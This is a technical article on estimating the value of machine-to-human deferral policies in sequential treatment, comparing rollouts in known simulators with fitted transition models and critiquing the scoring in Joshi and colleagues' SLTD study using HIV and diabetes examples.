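# Estimating the value of a policy that defers to a human: rollouts in a known simulator and in a fitted transition model

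## What the evaluation has to estimate

Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that studies systems in which a model makes some decisions and passes the rest to a human. The rule for who makes each decision is called a deferral policy. When decisions come in sequence, as in the treatment of a chronic illness, the policy is hard to judge by inspection because handing over one decision changes the situations in which later ones arise. Designers therefore usually want to estimate how well the model and the human would do together before anyone relies on them. A common method is to simulate many courses of treatment and average the results.

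The simulation requires a model of how patients respond to treatment. In a few problems, that model is a simulator with known rules. In most, someone has to estimate it from records of past patients, and the estimate can have errors that more computation does not fix.

### One patient, several visits

A patient with HIV visits a clinic every few months. At each visit, the clinic measures the virus in the blood and counts immune cells, and someone chooses a combination of drugs. The *state* consists of these measurements and anything else that affects what happens next, such as earlier drugs. The *action* is the drug combination. The *reward* is a number that scores the visit, higher when the patient is doing better. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action. They can also change over time, and in HIV they do, because the virus evolves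 in response to the drugs. An *episode* is the patient's full series of visits, and the *horizon*, $T$, is the number of visits. A *policy* assigns a probability to every action in every state. This setup is called a finite-horizon Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action.

The evaluation involves four policies. The *target policy* $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ is the machine's fixed way of choosing drugs. The *expert policy* $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ is the policy the evaluator assumes the human follows after taking over. The *logging policy* is whatever produced the recorded data. The *deferral policy* $g(s,t)$ equals 1 if the human acts in state $s$ at time $t$, and 0 if the machine does.

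Papers do not always keep these apart. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, introduced a method named Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), and their general set-up has a single symbol for the logging policy and the expert policy. That is reasonable if the doctors who made the records are the doctors who will take over. In their HIV studies, though, the therapy on the human side came from treatment guidelines and clinical collaborators. "Target policy" is a trap as well: Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use it, as much of the evaluation literature does, for the policy under evaluation. Here that policy is a different object, the *combined policy*, which joins the machine and the human:

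$$\pi_g(a \mid s,t) = g(s,t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s,t) + \big(1-g(s,t)\big)\,\pi_{\text{tar}}(a \mid s,t)$$

Since $g$ is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms always drops out. If the target policy would switch drugs with probability 0.1 and the expert with probability 0.8, the combined policy switches with probability 0.8 where $g=1$ and 0.1 where $g=0$. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, use the same mixture, but their version of $g$ is 1 when the machine acts and can also take values between 0 and 1.

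### Value and deferral frequency

The *value* of the combined policy is the expected total reward of an episode, and its *deferral frequency* is the expected share of steps at which the human acts:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad f = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t,t)\Big]$$

Both expectations run over the starting state, the draws of actions from $\pi_g$ and the draws of next states from the dynamics.

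An invented example is small enough to work out by hand. A patient comes for three visits. The virus is either suppressed or failing, each visit with a suppressed virus earns a reward of 1, and everyone starts suppressed. The machine always keeps the current pills and the human always switches. A suppressed patient is still suppressed at the next visit with probability 0.7 on the current pills and 0.9 after a switch. A failing patient recovers with probability 0.1 on the current pills and 0.5 after a switch. With the machine alone, the chance of suppression at the three visits is 1, then 0.7, then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52, which makes a value of 2.22. The same arithmetic for other rules gives this:

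| Deferral policy | Value | Deferral frequency | Value minus 0.3 per deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Defer when the virus is failing | 2.34 | 0.22 | 2.14 |
| Defer at the first visit only | 2.54 | 0.33 | 2.24 |
| Always defer | 2.76 | 1 | 1.86 |

Before any penalty for deferral, calling the human every time gives the highest value, as it must in an example where the human's choice is better in every state. When 0.3 is subtracted for each deferral, the same rule ranks last. Part of its penalty comes from a third deferral that cannot raise the total, because the episode ends before the new drugs take effect. This is an artefact of the short horizon, and it also occurs in real evaluations with a fixed horizon. The value with the penalty subtracted measures the whole arrangement, including the human's time, while the value without it measures only what happens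 to the patient.

Joshi and colleagues report the second kind, along with the deferral frequency $f$. Their method uses a deferral cost $c$ to decide whether to defer, but they do not subtract it from the values in their main results. This is more useful to readers. With a constant cost per deferral, the net value is $V - cTf$, so a reader who has $V$ and $f$ can calculate it for any $c$. Recovering $V$ from a net value requires knowing both $c$ and $f$.

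Straitouri and colleagues instead include a cost in the value function for giving control to the human or to the machine. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020) use separate cost terms for what happens in the environment, who holds control, and each change of control. They include the third because every handover puts extra mental load on the human. If the switching cost matters, $V$ and $f$ are no longer enough, because two rules with the same deferral frequency can differ a good deal in how often they switch control.

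The deferral frequency, like the value, depends on the dynamics as well as the rule, because the rule defers only in states that patients reach. An evaluation with the wrong dynamics therefore gets both the workload and the outcome wrong. For example, if the true probability that a patient on the current pills stays suppressed is 0.8 instead of 0.7, the same rule of deferring on failing patients has a frequency of 0.15 instead of 0.22.

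### Why a labelled test set is enough for one-off deferral

The first work on learning to defer dealt with classification, where none of this machinery is necessary. In Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), *Predict Responsibly*, a model either predicts a label or passes the case to a decision-maker, and the system's output is the model's prediction in the first case and the decision-maker's in the second. The likelihood that they maximise is a product over separate examples. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of a classifier $h$ with a rejector $r$ (their deferral rule) as

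$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=0} + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}_{r(x)=1}\big]$$

where $x$ is the case, $y$ the correct label and $m$ the expert's prediction. The cases are independent draws from one distribution.

To score a rule that assigns each case to a machine or an expert, the evaluator uses fresh cases for which the data include both the label and the expert's prediction. For each case, the evaluator checks whether the one the rule picks was right, then averages the results. The evaluator can score any number of rules on the same cases because the result of either choice is known. Deferring on one case, such as sending a chest X-ray to a radiologist, does not affect the next case.

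For the HIV patient, the lookup fails at the second visit because the record covers only what happened after the drugs the patient received. It doesn't include the state that other drugs would have led to, or anything after it. In the worked example, deferring the first visit to the human lowers the chance of virological failure at the second from 0.3 to 0.1. It also reduces the human's later work. If a clinic already defers every patient with virological failure, deferring the first visit as well lowers the expected number of later deferrals from 0.66 to 0.42.

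The choice of rule changes for the same reason. Mozannar and Sontag show that if only errors count, the best one-off rule defers wherever the classifier is no more likely to be right than the expert. A rule that compares only immediate results gives no reason to defer at the first visit of the example, because the reward there is 1 whoever chooses, but deferring there raises the value from 2.22 to 2.54. Joshi and colleagues call the earlier methods myopic for this reason.

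The line between the two settings does not run between diagnosis and treatment. Classification itself becomes sequential once a deferral leaves a mark on the human. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let each deferred image add one unit to the expert's workload, and the expert's accuracy depends on that workload. In one of their example curves it starts at 0.9, rises to 1 as the expert warms up and then sinks towards 0.7. The images still arrive independently of anyone's decisions. What links them is the tired human, so workload has to be part of the state. (Their $g$, incidentally, is the probability that the AI predicts.)

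In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a queue links the cases. Experts can review only a limited number of a language model's answers per round, so deferring an answer while others are waiting lengthens the wait. The best policy in the paper's model compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of review plus the expected extra cost to later queries. If the experts always clear the queue before the next round, that extra cost disappears and each case can again be treated separately.

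Effects of this kind are hard to estimate because old records may not contain them. Straitouri and colleagues warn that switching control may worsen the human's decisions in ways that are hard to foresee from data on humans who worked alone. An expert policy taken from such data describes how people decide when they never have to take over a case partway through.

### Two ways to draw the next state

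The most direct way to learn the value of a combined policy is to run it and measure the outcomes. Jiang and Li note that running a policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. In a clinic, testing a deferral policy means letting the machine prescribe wherever $g=0$, before the evaluator knows whether it should. The evaluator does have a log of earlier patients, but some other policy chose their treatment. Estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced is called *off-policy evaluation*.

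Logs from the expert do not get around this. If the human in the worked example treated every patient in the log, the average total reward there would be about 2.76. That is a fine estimate for the human alone, and far off for the rule that defers only on failing patients, whose value is 2.34. The evaluator has to correct for the difference between policies, either by reweighting the logged episodes or by fitting a model of the dynamics and running the new policy inside it. *Rollouts*, episodes simulated one step at a time, are the usual means of doing the latter:

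```
1  s ← draw from starting states;  total ← 0;  deferred ← 0
2  for t = 1, ..., T:
3      a ← draw from expert policy if g(s,t) = 1, else from target policy
4      total ← total + r(s,a);  deferred ← deferred + g(s,t)
5      s ← draw from P_t( · | s, a)
6  return total, deferred / T
```

Averaging the two outputs over many runs gives estimates of $V$ and $f$. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use nearly the same loop in their learning algorithm. It picks who acts, draws the action and then draws the next state, but in their case real agents act in the real environment.

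If the two routes share the starting states and the reward function, they differ only in line 5. In a known simulator, $P_t$ is the simulator's own transition rule. With logged data, a fitted model $\hat P_t$ replaces it, commonly one that maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions. *Model-based* evaluation often fits more than the transitions. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the approach as estimating the dynamics, the rewards and the condition for ending an episode from historical data. Line 4 and the stopping rule then change too.

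The logging policy appears nowhere in the loop. In a known simulator, the estimate needs no correction for it, even if someone learned the deferral rule from logged data, because every action comes from the combined policy and every next state from the simulator's true dynamics. With a fitted model, the logging policy still affects the estimate through $\hat P_t$, since it determined which actions the log contains and in which states. Jiang and Li note that estimates from a fitted model have low variance and negligible bias when the state description is exact and every state–action pair appears often enough, but that in real problems many pairs never appear. Problems can also arise when the pairs that are common in the log are not the ones the evaluated policy visits. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) argues that the fitting criterion should take account of the states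 and actions that the evaluated policy visits, which an ordinary fit to the log ignores.

In the three-visit example, the human always switches drugs, so a log of the human's patients has no record of anyone staying on the current pills, which is all the machine ever does. The fitted model still needs transition probabilities for staying on them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues treat all next states as equally likely, as a placeholder while their algorithm gathers more data. An evaluator who did the same with a fixed log would get a value of 2.0 both for never deferring and for deferring on failing patients, and would conclude that the human adds nothing. The true values are 2.22 and 2.34, respectively. More rollouts in the fitted model would make the estimates of 2.0 more precise but would not correct them.

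## How one published study scored its deferral policy

Joshi and colleagues report results from both known and fitted dynamics in one table. To score SLTD, their deferral method, they ran rollouts in the true dynamics of a toy problem and of a diabetes simulator. Nobody knows the true dynamics of HIV treatment, so for two HIV studies they used a model fitted to patient records by maximum likelihood. All four columns have the same layout and kind of error bar, so readers could easily mistake the HIV figures for the same sort of evidence as the rest.

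SLTD also needs a model of the dynamics before scoring begins, because it learns when to defer by estimating what is likely to happen next. This learned model is separate from the dynamics that produce the scores in the toy problem and the diabetes simulator, but the two may be closely related in the HIV studies.

### How SLTD learns when to defer

The method starts from a log of episodes, a fixed target policy and an expert policy, and has four steps:

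1. For each time step, estimate a *posterior* over the dynamics from the records of that step. A posterior is a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities, given the data.
2. Draw $K = 200$ models from the posteriors. Each is a full set of transition probabilities for every time step.
3. Start at the last time step and go backwards. For each state and each sampled model, calculate the expected total reward from that point on if the machine acts now, and again if the human acts now. In both cases the steps after this one follow the deferral rule already worked out for them.
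4. Count the share of sampled models in which the human's total beats the machine's by more than the deferral cost $c$. If that share is above a threshold $\tau$, defer in that state at that time.

In symbols, with $k$ numbering the sampled models:

$$\tilde g(s,t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[V^{k}_{\text{human now}}(s) - V^{k}_{\text{machine now}}(s) > c\big], \qquad g(s,t) = \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde g(s,t) > \tau\big]$$

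The two totals differ only in who acts at time $t$, so the comparison is between deferring now and waiting one step before reconsidering. Joshi and colleagues repeat the procedure on five random resamples (bootstraps) of the log.

For discrete states, the posterior comes from a Dirichlet prior, which is equivalent to adding a few imaginary records of each transition to the real counts. Suppose three patients in the log had a failing virus at the second visit and stayed on their pills, and one of them recovered. With one imaginary record of each outcome, the posterior for the chance of recovery has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that chance would vary widely across the sampled models. With 300 such patients and 100 recoveries, the standard deviation drops below 0.03. For continuous states, the method uses a normal distribution with an uncertain mean and spread. It estimates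 each time step separately, which avoids assumptions about how the dynamics change over time, but each estimate can use only that step's records.

The three-visit HIV example is small enough to work through the backward pass by hand, using its true probabilities and a deferral cost of $c = 0.22$. At the third visit, switching drugs gains nothing, so the rule never defers. At the second visit, switching raises the chance of suppression at the third by 0.4 for a failing patient and by 0.2 for a suppressed one, so the rule defers only on failing patients. Given that later rule, the expected total for a suppressed patient at the first visit is 2.34 if the machine acts and 2.58 if the human does. The gain of 0.24 exceeds the cost, so the rule defers even though the patient is doing well. Joshi and colleagues call this *pre-emptive* deferral.

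In the equations as printed, the cost $c$ counts against the current deferral but not against any later ones. Deferring at the first visit lowers the chance of needing the human at the second from 0.3 to 0.1, and the recursion leaves out that saving. If it counted $c$ for every deferral, deferring at the first visit would be worthwhile for any $c$ up to 0.30, but as printed the limit is 0.24. This changes which rule SLTD learns, but the rollouts can still score that rule correctly. The omission would matter most to a clinic that set $c$ to the real price of a doctor's time. Joshi and colleagues instead tried a range of values and reported the best.

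When the dynamics are uncertain, the decision also depends on $\tau$. Suppose the gain from deferring is 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 in five sampled models. With $c = 0.22$, the gain exceeds the cost in three of the five, a share of 0.6, so the rule defers if $\tau$ is 0.4 but not if it is 0.8. The share ignores the size of the gains. If the gain were $-0.1$ in four models and 3 in the fifth, the average would be 0.52, well above the cost, but the share would be only 0.2 and the rule would not defer at $\tau = 0.4$. A low $\tau$ makes this less likely. At $\tau = 0$, the rule defers if the gain exceeds the cost in just one model out of 200.

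### A toy problem, a simulator and a patient database

The toy problem has eight states, numbered 0 to 7, two actions and 15 steps. Every episode begins in state 0 and moves towards state 7, where it stays. The reward is −5 in state 6 and +1 in every other state. At first, action $a_0$ lowers the chance of landing in state 6 and $a_1$ raises it. From step 5 to step 12, the actions swap roles and state 6 becomes increasingly likely. Joshi and colleagues designed the target policy to favour the worse action in states 2, 3 and 4 before and after the swap. They therefore know in advance that a good rule defers in those states, while the reward is still +1.

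The diabetes experiment used an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. It models the blood glucose of adolescent patients in 24-hour episodes, each with 96 steps of 15 minutes. The policies receive glucose as one of 13 bands and choose among 25 actions, which combine five levels of insulin with five levels of bolus. The reward is the change in risk between the last two glucose readings.

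Each episode draws two patients at random and gradually turns the first into the second, so the dynamics change as insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other properties of the body shift. With time in minutes, the blending formula reaches the halfway point after about 10.5 hours and completes the change after about 21. The target policy comes from patients who did not change, so it becomes less suitable as the day goes on, and a simulated clinician can take over.

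The simulator tracks much more about the patient than the 13 glucose bands. SLTD learns from the bands, but the rollouts take place in the full simulator. If the bands leave out something that matters for the deferral decision, the score will rightly be lower.

The HIV studies draw on EuResist, a database of more than 65,000 people treated between 1983 and 2018. Joshi and colleagues used 32,960 of them, whose records cover 14 years on average and are grouped into intervals of four to six months. The 25 actions are the most common drug combinations, and the state includes immune cell counts and the amount of virus in the blood. The virus itself causes the dynamics to change, so Joshi and colleagues did not have to add changes artificially.

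In the first case study, the machine uses a first-line therapy, the kind that doctors try first. Its policy comes from Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards which actions work best in the long run. Deferral moves the patient to a second-line therapy from medical guidelines, in response to possible drug resistance. In the second, the machine uses a first-line therapy typical for patients with HIV subtype C, and deferral switches to a different first-line therapy, which clinical collaborators proposed for patients with what the paper calls subtype M. Both case studies are therefore about whether and when one course of drugs should replace another, and neither considers how an individual doctor would react to a handover.

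### The scores

Each method's value and deferral frequency are averages over the same 1,000 rollouts. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), explains this choice. Researchers commonly judge one-off deferral methods by the accuracy of the treatments they recommend, but that would be an unfair way to compare them with a method that aims at long-term outcomes.

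That version had no HIV data. Its third setting was a sepsis simulator with 720 states, and every score in that version came from true dynamics. *Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making*, a workshop version by Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, also mentions only synthetic and semi-synthetic simulators in its abstract. The study introduced the fitted scoring model when it added the HIV records.

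These are the results in the December 2022 version, with error bars of two standard errors:

| Setting | Dynamics used for scoring | SLTD value | SLTD deferral frequency | Target policy alone | Expert policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | True | 8.029 ± 0.039 | 0.509 | −1.80 ± 0.071 | 5.485 ± 0.035 |
| Diabetes | True | 36.931 ± 0.166 | 0.396 | 13.202 ± 0.162 | 34.241 ± 0.151 |
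| HIV, case I | Fitted | 14.792 ± 0.267 | 0.342 | 5.837 ± 0.171 | 14.124 ± 0.592 |
| HIV, case II | Fitted | 8.754 ± 0.125 | 0.461 | 3.292 ± 0.274 | 5.629 ± 0.159 |

SLTD scores higher than both the machine and the human in every row. In the toy problem, a visit to the bad state scores 6 points less than a visit to any other state, so the number of visits can be calculated from the values. Episodes average 2.8 visits under the target policy, 1.6 under the expert policy and 1.2 under SLTD.

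Subtracting a deferral cost from these values would never put the expert alone ahead of SLTD, which has the higher value and calls the human less often. In the toy domain, SLTD defers about 7.6 times per episode and gains 9.8 points over the machine alone, so it stays ahead of the machine as long as the deferral cost is below about 1.29 points. In the diabetes simulator it defers about 38 times and gains 23.7 points, which puts the limit near 0.62. The limit for HIV can't be calculated because Joshi and colleagues do not state how many steps an HIV rollout has. They also do not give a formula for the HIV reward, so readers can't check what a value of 14.792 means clinically.

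The margin over the expert policy is less certain in the first HIV study than in the second study. In the first, the difference is 0.67, and two standard errors of that difference are 0.65 if the two estimates are independent, so the result is borderline even if the fitted model is right. In the second, SLTD is ahead by 3.1, far outside the error bars, so any doubt has to be about the model.

For the first HIV study, the paper's table also includes the one-off method of Madras and colleagues, which Joshi and colleagues adapted to switch between the same machine and the same human. It deferred at 40% of steps and scored 3.330, worse than the machine or the human alone. Deferring to a better decision-maker at the wrong times can apparently lose value, at least in this fitted model.

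A variant of SLTD that assumes unchanging dynamics scored 5.588 in the toy problem, where it deferred at every step, and 11.020 in the first HIV study. Joshi and colleagues take the gaps between these scores and SLTD's as evidence that modelling the change is worthwhile. In their 2021 toy problem, however, where randomness grew over time but the better action never swapped, the variant did slightly better than SLTD, at 5.937 against 5.845. They attributed this to the variant's ability to pool records from all time steps, which gave it more data for each estimate. SLTD's gain therefore depends on how strongly the dynamics change. The designers set the amount of change in the toy problem and the diabetes simulator, while in the HIV studies it depends on what the fitted scoring model contains.

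### What the December 2022 version leaves out

Near the end of the appendix, Joshi and colleagues warn that for HIV "the analysis may be biased if the ML-estimate is biased", where ML stands for maximum likelihood. The warning accompanies a side comparison between sampling one model and sampling 200, but it applies equally to the main HIV results, which also come from rollouts in maximum-likelihood dynamics. Their argument for sampling many models strengthens the warning, because they write that a maximum-likelihood fit rests on assumptions that may be wrong, and that the error can make relying on the machine look better than it is. SLTD avoids relying on a single such fit when it learns when to defer, but the HIV scores depend on one.

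They could also measure part of the problem. For a sample episode, they ran SLTD until its first deferral, simulated 10,000 continuations, and split the variance of the outcome into parts due to chance and to disagreement among the sampled models. Disagreement accounted for about 1% of the variance in both the toy problem and the diabetes simulator. They did not report this split for HIV, the only setting where the true dynamics were not available for scoring.

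A reader cannot judge how large the bias might be without knowing what the scoring model was. Maximum likelihood can fit almost any kind of model, and Joshi and colleagues do not specify which kind they used for HIV, or whether its transition probabilities change from one time step to the next. SLTD's main assumption is that transition probabilities change over time, which the unchanging variant does not assume, so the scores could favour either method just because the scoring model shares its assumption.

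The description of the HIV state is also ambiguous. The main text mentions "100 continuous states" of cell counts and viral loads, and the appendix adds mutations. If this means 100 groups of similar patients, there are 2,500 combinations of state and action at each time step. Each of the 32,960 patients supplies at most one record per step, so the average combination has at most about 13 records for estimating the probabilities of 100 possible next states. Common drugs would have many more records and rare ones hardly any. If it means 100 separate measurements, the model must be of a completely different type and would have different errors.

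Joshi and colleagues also do not describe splitting the HIV patients into one group for learning the deferral rule and another for fitting the scoring model. If both used the same records, SLTD would overvalue a treatment that happened to do well in those records, and the rollouts would repeat the error. This cannot happen in the toy problem or the diabetes simulator, because the rollouts there use the true dynamics, which are unaffected by chance outcomes in the logged data.

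The last omission concerns the error bars. The label is "2 s.e.", with no indication of what the standard errors are taken over. The obvious guess is the 1,000 rollouts, but in the toy problem that turns out to be impossible. With 15 steps that each pay +1 or −5, an episode's total can only be 15, 9, 3, −3 and so on down in sixes. The expert policy's average is 5.485. The totals are as tightly packed as they can be around that average when every episode scores either 3 or 9, and the standard deviation is then

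$$\sqrt{(9-5.485)(5.485-3)} \approx 2.96$$

Two standard errors over 1,000 rollouts would be at least 0.19. The published figure is 0.035, which would require at least 28,000 rollouts. The mismatch remains if we count 14 or 16 rewards per episode instead of 15. Joshi and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds, so the error bars may come from some pooling of runs or from a different calculation.

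This hardly matters for the toy problem, since the gaps between methods are much larger than any plausible error bar. It matters more for the first HIV study, where SLTD's lead over the expert policy is about the size of the error. If the error bars in that study reflect only repeated rollouts in one fitted model, they leave out the uncertainty from fitting that model to one set of patients.

The code for the HIV rollouts would settle most of these points, since it would have to define the reward, the number of steps and the form of the fitted model. The December 2022 appendix mentions a code appendix with a list of the software needed to reproduce the results. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, has no code link for this paper, though it has one for many others from 2023. Joshi and colleagues published the work that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with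 the same abstract as the December 2022 version. ML Anthology links to the journal's PDF and to the paper's page on OpenReview, where the journal posts its reviews.

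## Running rollouts in a known simulator with a simulated human

The main doubt about SLTD's HIV scores doesn't apply to its scores for the toy problem and the diabetes simulator, but those scores have other sources of error. Running more rollouts would reduce the sampling error, but the code that joins the two policies may still have bugs, the simulator may differ from real patients, and the simulated human may differ from real clinicians.

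### The average total and its error

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ independent rollouts of a fixed combined policy and gets total rewards $G_1,\dots,G_n$. Each rollout draws its starting state, actions and next states from the same distributions that appear in the definition of the value $V$. Each total therefore has expectation $V$, and so does the average:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat V] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[G_i] = V$$

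Such an estimate is *unbiased*. It may be too high for one batch of rollouts and too low for another, but it is not systematically higher or lower than $V$, the policy's value in that simulator. This holds for any number of rollouts and any deferral rule, including a badly learned one, provided the evaluator chose the rule before seeing the scores.

*Monte Carlo error* is the gap between $\hat V$ and $V$ that comes from running finitely many rollouts. Its typical size is the standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total across episodes. In the three-visit HIV example, a patient whom the machine always treats gets a total of 3, 2 or 1 with probabilities 0.49, 0.24 and 0.27, so the true value is 2.22 and $\sigma$ is 0.84. With 1,000 rollouts, two standard errors are about 0.05. Halving that takes 4,000 rollouts.

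The evaluator has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same rollouts, and that estimate can be wrong when bad outcomes are rare. If one simulated patient in a thousand has a catastrophe, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing none. The average is then too high, and the standard error doesn't reflect the missing catastrophes.

The standard error also covers only one learned rule, and training again on a different log would give a different rule with a different value. Joshi and colleagues' error bars seem to include some of this variation. Their adaptation of Mozannar and Sontag's method scored 6.369 ± 2.226 in the toy problem, where totals can only lie between −69 and 15. Given that average and range, two standard errors over 1,000 rollouts of a single rule could not exceed about 1.6, so the five training runs probably produced rules of very different quality.

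Rollouts are unnecessary for a small problem with known dynamics. The toy problem has 8 states and 15 steps, so an evaluator can work backwards from the last step and calculate 120 expected totals, one for each state and time. The result has no Monte Carlo error, and it makes a good test of the rollout code.

### Comparing two policies on the same random numbers

Usually we want to know which of two policies is better, and by how much. In the HIV example, deferring on failing patients has a value 0.12 higher than never deferring. With 1,000 separate rollouts of each policy, twice the standard error of the difference is 0.07, so the estimated gain could easily be 0.06 or 0.18.

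Much of that noise arises because one policy happens to get luckier patients. *Common random numbers* remove it by using the same random draws for both policies. For each simulated patient, the evaluator draws one number between 0 and 1 per visit, and the virus is suppressed at the next visit if the number is below the relevant probability. Both policies start with the machine treating a suppressed patient, so both reach the same state at the second visit. If the virus is still suppressed, the machine acts again in both runs and the third visit is the same too. The outcomes differ only if the virus is not suppressed at the second visit (probability 0.3) and the next number falls between 0.1 and 0.5 (probability 0.4), in which case the human's switch of drugs works and the old pills would not have. In 12% of the pairs the difference is therefore 1, and in the rest it is 0. Two standard errors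 drop to 0.02, a precision that would otherwise take about 12 times as many rollouts.

In general, for policies $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_A-G_B)=\mathrm{Var}(G_A)+\mathrm{Var}(G_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_A,G_B)$$

The covariance is zero with separate runs and usually, but not always, positive when the runs share random numbers. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) says that only some kinds of model guarantee a reduction in variance, and that the only way to measure the effect is to repeat the runs without the technique. The second claim seems too pessimistic for a plain difference of averages. Sharing random numbers doesn't change the distribution of each policy's own totals, so the evaluator can add the two sample variances to estimate the variance with separate runs, then compare that sum with the variance of the paired differences.

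A more common problem is that paired runs stop using the same random numbers for the same events partway through. Many simulators take all their random numbers from one stream. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes an epidemic model in which one extra infection shifts the stream, so every later event gets a different number from the one it had in the baseline. Deferral causes the same mismatch, from the first deferral on, if the machine's choice is deterministic and the human's needs a random draw. The remedy is to tie each number to an episode, a time step and a purpose, such as "action" or "next state".

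The analysis also has to account for the pairing. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) suggests shuffling each policy's results before comparing their distributions, because the shared random numbers make the two samples correlated. For a difference in averages, shuffling discards useful information. The difference stays the same, but an evaluator who then treats the runs as independent will report an error of 0.07 instead of 0.02.

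In the diabetes simulator, SLTD scored 36.931 ± 0.166, and a variant that considers only the immediate reward when deciding whether to defer scored 36.819 ± 0.23. The difference is 0.11, and two standard errors of that difference are 0.28, so we can't tell from the printed figures whether looking ahead helps in this problem. Running both methods on the same pairs of patients, with the same meals and sensor noise, might have settled the question.

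### Two rules with known answers

In any simulator, an evaluator can test the deferral code with two rules whose values can also be computed without it. A rule that always defers is the expert policy, and one that never defers is the target policy. Running each rule through the deferral code should give the same score as running the corresponding policy on its own, up to Monte Carlo error. The test requires two extra batches of rollouts. If the runs use common random numbers, the scores must agree to the last digit, and any difference is a bug.

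Joshi and colleagues don't describe running this test, but their results include it because several of their methods ended up deferring at every step or at none. Augmented-MDP, in the table below, is a baseline that treats permanently handing over to the human as an additional action.

| Setting | Method | Deferral frequency | Value | Policy on its own | Gap | Two s.e. of the gap, from the printed errors |
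|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | SLTD, unchanging dynamics | 1.000 | 34.326 | 34.241 (expert) | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Diabetes | The same, one sampled model | 1.000 | 34.320 | 34.241 (expert) | 0.079 | 0.231 |
| Diabetes | Augmented-MDP | 0.000 | 13.273 | 13.202 (target) | 0.071 | 0.205 |
| Toy | SLTD, unchanging dynamics | 1.000 | 5.588 | 5.485 (expert) | 0.103 | 0.059 |
| Toy | SLTD, immediate reward only | 1.000 | 5.578 | 5.485 (expert) | 0.093 | 0.061 |
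| Toy | Unchanging, one sampled model | 1.000 | 5.575 | 5.485 (expert) | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Toy | Immediate reward, one sampled model | 1.000 | 5.595 | 5.485 (expert) | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| Toy | Madras and colleagues, adapted | 1.000 | 5.731 | 5.485 (expert) | 0.246 | 0.226 |

The diabetes rows are consistent with this and confirm that the printed values exclude the deferral cost. The first method in the table used a cost of 0.5 per deferral, so including it would have lowered the method's score by 48 points over 96 deferrals.

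All five scores in the toy rows are higher than the expert's, and the four SLTD variants are higher by 3 to 4 standard errors. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because a printed frequency of 1.000 means the machine acted in at most about one episode in 130, and each of those episodes would have to gain about 12 points to raise the average by 0.09.

The error bars may be too small. Totals in the toy problem change in steps of 6, so two standard errors of the gap would be at least 0.26 with 1,000 rollouts per score and at least 0.12 with 5,000 (all five seeds pooled). The gaps for the SLTD variants fall within both margins. But the scores seem to come from more than 1,000 rollouts, since 1,000 episodes of 15 steps can average 5.484 or 5.490 but nothing in between. If the number was much larger than 5,000, the gaps are real.

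Another possible cause is tuning. Joshi and colleagues ran each SLTD variant with 11 deferral costs and 6 thresholds and reported the best of the 66 results, whereas the expert policy had nothing to tune. Many of those settings may have led to the same always-defer rule, in which case the best result was just the batch of rollouts that scored highest by chance. That would raise every tuned score slightly, which is consistent with the three diabetes gaps also being positive. This is an inference from the reported numbers, and a single score for the expert policy that was low by chance would explain the toy gaps equally well. Either way, the discrepancy is about 0.1, which is small compared with SLTD's lead of 2.5 over the expert policy in the toy problem.

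No method in the HIV studies deferred always or never, so the test is missing where the scoring model is least certain.

This check would catch an expert policy that differs between the two pieces of code, or a cost that only one of them subtracts. It can't catch a rule that reads the wrong state or time step, because a rule that always gives the same answer does so whatever it reads. The exact calculation in a small problem is better for finding those errors.

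### From the simulator to patients

An unbiased estimate of a policy's value in a simulator can be far from its value in a clinic. Suppose the true chance that a patient on the current pills stays suppressed is 0.7, but the simulator uses 0.8. A million rollouts would estimate the value of never deferring as 2.46, with a standard error below 0.001, but the true value is 2.22. Always deferring has a value of 2.76 in both the simulator and the clinic, so the simulator would understate the gain from deferring to the human as 0.30 instead of 0.54.

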